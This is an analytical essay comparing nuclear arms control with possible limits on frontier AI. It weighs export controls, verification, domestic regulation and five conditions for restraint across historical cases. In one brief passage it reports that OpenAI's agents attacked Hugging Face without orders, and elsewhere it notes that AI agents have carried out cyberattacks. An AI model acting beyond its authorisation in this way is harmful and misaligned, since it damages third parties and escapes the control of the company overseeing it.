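*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced only two. A president who signed a missile treaty could order the army to destroy the missiles, but because companies build most of these models, a country would need laws, and officials able to enforce them, before it could comply with an AI treaty.

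Partly for this reason, some specialists would start with domestic law. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons, and that international frameworks should come later. American history partly supports them, since Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in August 1946, long before the first major arms treaties. But AI companies say they cannot slow down alone, and governments may think the same about their own countries, so strict domestic laws may also depend on some understanding with rival countries.

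Gibbons finds one useful similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that eventually affects millions of people. In both cases, people have objected to giving one person so much power. But the harm from a model comes later, and mostly through what its users do. Gibbons quotes LaRoche and Panda, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

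### Civilian value and scarce inputs

AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power provides less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, while AI is useful across the economy. A country that gave up nuclear power could burn gas or build wind farms instead, but advanced AI has no comparable substitute. A treaty that stopped only the largest training runs would still let countries keep the models they already had.

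Klyman and Piliero think nuclear controls also benefit from a sharp line between peaceful and military work, because civilians don't need to reprocess fuel or enrich uranium to bomb grade. They exaggerate how sharp the line is, since Japan built its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to recover plutonium for power stations. Their stronger point is that the same AI model can help a chemist design a medicine or a terrorist design a poison, with no change in equipment that an inspector could notice.

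Horowitz and Kahn's main objection is that AI chips do not meet the condition that nuclear controls depend on. They describe the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They argue that smugglers already move AI chips, Chinese companies may learn to make equivalents, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. They think export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot prevent it.

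Restricting China's supply of chips may fail in the long run, but so far the shortage has kept its largest data centres far behind America's. Uranium also proved harder to monopolise than General Groves expected. Both histories suggest that suppliers can delay others for a while but tend to overestimate how long the delay will last.

### No agreed danger and no obvious stopping point

Hiroshima showed every government what a nuclear weapon could do, but no event has done the same for AI. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", because it may spread gradually through the economy and the armed forces, as electricity did. A sudden breakthrough might also go unnoticed, since it might leave no physical trace. Even after American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb in 1949, some analysts wondered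 whether an accident had produced them, and President Truman doubted for years that the Soviets had a bomb.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, rather than to a sudden nuclear attack. It argues that the comparison with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. This may be good advice for policymakers, but a slow and indirect danger is also harder to negotiate about. Governments acted on nuclear fallout once scientists could measure it in milk and children's teeth.

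Critics also disagree about how much an advantage in AI is worth. Horowitz and Kahn say that the main strategic change with nuclear weapons comes from having one at all, since even a crude bomb changes how other states behave. They say the benefits of AI increase gradually as it gets better. If so, a country that falls slightly behind loses only a little, which should make restraint easier. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might change this by giving the first country to build it a lasting lead.

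Klyman and Piliero point out that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI offers advantages that "don't plateau", which makes restraint harder. In the late 1960s the Pentagon calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76 per cent of Soviet industry and that 800 would destroy 77 per cent. A government with enough warheads to survive an attack and retaliate could therefore accept a limit without losing much. No one has identified a similar point of diminishing returns for AI. A government might fear that a rival's slightly better model would help to build a much better one, so no level of AI would seem like enough.

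AI systems may also act in ways that nobody intended. A missile stays in its silo until someone launches it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders from the company. A government could therefore break an AI agreement by accident, and might not know it had. The same danger could lead rivals to cooperate, since neither would benefit from a system that neither controls. Panda warns that the most dangerous moments in nuclear history came from misunderstanding, poor communication and bad incentives as well as from the weapons. By that reasoning, a developer could cause a disaster even with a model that follows instructions.

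### What the comparison can still teach

Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks critics overlook what people use the comparison for. In her review of 43 works, she finds three uses that do not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons.

Concepts from nuclear strategy can help us think about other dangerous competitions, even when the details differ. For example, Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the logic of arms races and patent races. They found that spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it may encourage developers to release immature systems sooner. They also found that a race is particularly dangerous when the competitors are evenly matched.

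Writers also draw warnings from nuclear history, as Boudreaux and colleagues did with the 1946 plan. The differences between uranium and AI can be instructive too, because it is useful to know which ideas worked for uranium but would fail for AI.

Finally, the history makes bold proposals, such as an international AI monopoly, sound less eccentric and easier to discuss. During the Second World War, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control of atomic energy, and within two years the United States had adopted the idea as policy.

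Hatz rebuts the claim that the comparison is useless, but not the objection to treating it as evidence that AI can be controlled. A treaty drafter can borrow the idea of an inspectorate from the IAEA without assuming that AI inspectors would succeed. To predict that they would, the drafter would need to show that AI resembles nuclear material in the ways that make nuclear inspections work.

How Hatz chose her sources also limits what they can show. She looked for works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Writers who think the nuclear past has little to teach would seldom meet those criteria. Her review is therefore good evidence of how people use the comparison, but weak evidence that the lessons they draw are correct. She also repeats Ord's caution that nobody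 can rerun history to see what else might have happened.

Critics and defenders of the nuclear analogy agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Hatz reports that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress the agency's limits and the differences between nuclear technology and AI. Panda and McKeon dislike many nuclear analogies but make an exception for verification. The specialists at the Federation's meeting doubted that anyone could recreate the whole non-proliferation system for AI, and instead favoured small agreements and regular contact between experts.

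The larger disagreement is about which models to use instead. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set common standards for technologies that many countries use. These bodies work well when everyone benefits from compatible, safe products, but they were not designed to stop a race. Klyman and Piliero would regulate behaviour. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres between their warships, without limiting either navy. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Such rules need less revision as technology changes, but they can be hard to enforce, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking agreement.

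Hatz found more optimism in studies of domestic safety rules. Nuclear regulators can require a company to show, before its plant operates, that certain risks will stay below a set level. Other writers want to copy nuclear liability laws, or the systems that power stations and airlines use to report accidents and near misses. A government could adopt these measures without a treaty, though they would not restrain developers in other countries.

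### Five conditions

The scores below also compare the historical cases on five conditions that might make restraint easier: few actors have to agree, those actors need physical inputs that others can control, the harm is visible, the actors lose little by abstaining, and outsiders can check compliance. The scores are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Few actors | Physical inputs | Visible harm | Low cost of abstaining | Checkable compliance | Result |
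|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence on fission, 1939 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Failed within weeks |
| American censorship of fission papers, 1940 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Kept papers out of print, but not from spies |
| International ownership of atomic energy, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Never adopted |
| Ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Members complied |
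| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly held |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Soviet Union cheated for nearly 20 years |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Held for seven months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Removed 2,692 missiles; ended in 2019 |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Declared stocks destroyed; some members cheated |
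| Norm against gene-edited babies, 2015 | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | He Jiankui broke it in 2018 |
| Limits on frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No binding international limit |

AI partly meets the condition of having few actors because a small number of American and Chinese companies train the leading models, but others follow some months behind and often publish their models' weights. Governments can restrict its physical inputs, chips and electricity, but developers keep needing fewer chips for the same result, and anyone can copy a finished model. The harm is partly visible because AI agents have already carried out cyberattacks, though no AI disaster has killed people on the scale of Hiroshima.

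Whether outsiders can check compliance with a limit on AI depends on what it covers. When Anthropic obeyed the June order to suspend two models, they went offline worldwide, as Rasser notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), so every customer could see that it had complied. A limit on training would be much harder to check, because inspectors cannot yet reliably tell what a data centre's chips are computing. Martin and Kelly are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can verify.

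AI's least favorable factor is how much developers would lose by abstaining. A company that stops may lose customers, investors and its best researchers, and its government may fear losing a military lead. Control failed in both earlier cases where abstaining was hard. Visible harm did not reliably predict success. Biologists paused their work over a danger that nobody had seen, while governments failed to agree on international ownership of nuclear technology soon after Hiroshima. Control can also fail when abstaining is easy. Nearly all scientists could easily avoid making gene-edited babies, but one still broke the norm.

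Ten past cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which could combine in 32 ways even if every score were just yes or no. The pattern is also partly circular, because it is easy to use whether people abstained to judge how much they would have lost by abstaining. The two attempts to keep fission research secret are better evidence, because they involved many of the same people and the same kind of information. Between 1939 and 1940, war made silence seem more urgent, and Breit's promise of later credit meant that scientists gave up less by staying silent.

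The losses from pausing AI could change too, since they depend partly on what rivals do. Anthropic would fall behind far less during its six-week delay if every competitor waited as well, although all the companies would still lose six weeks of progress.
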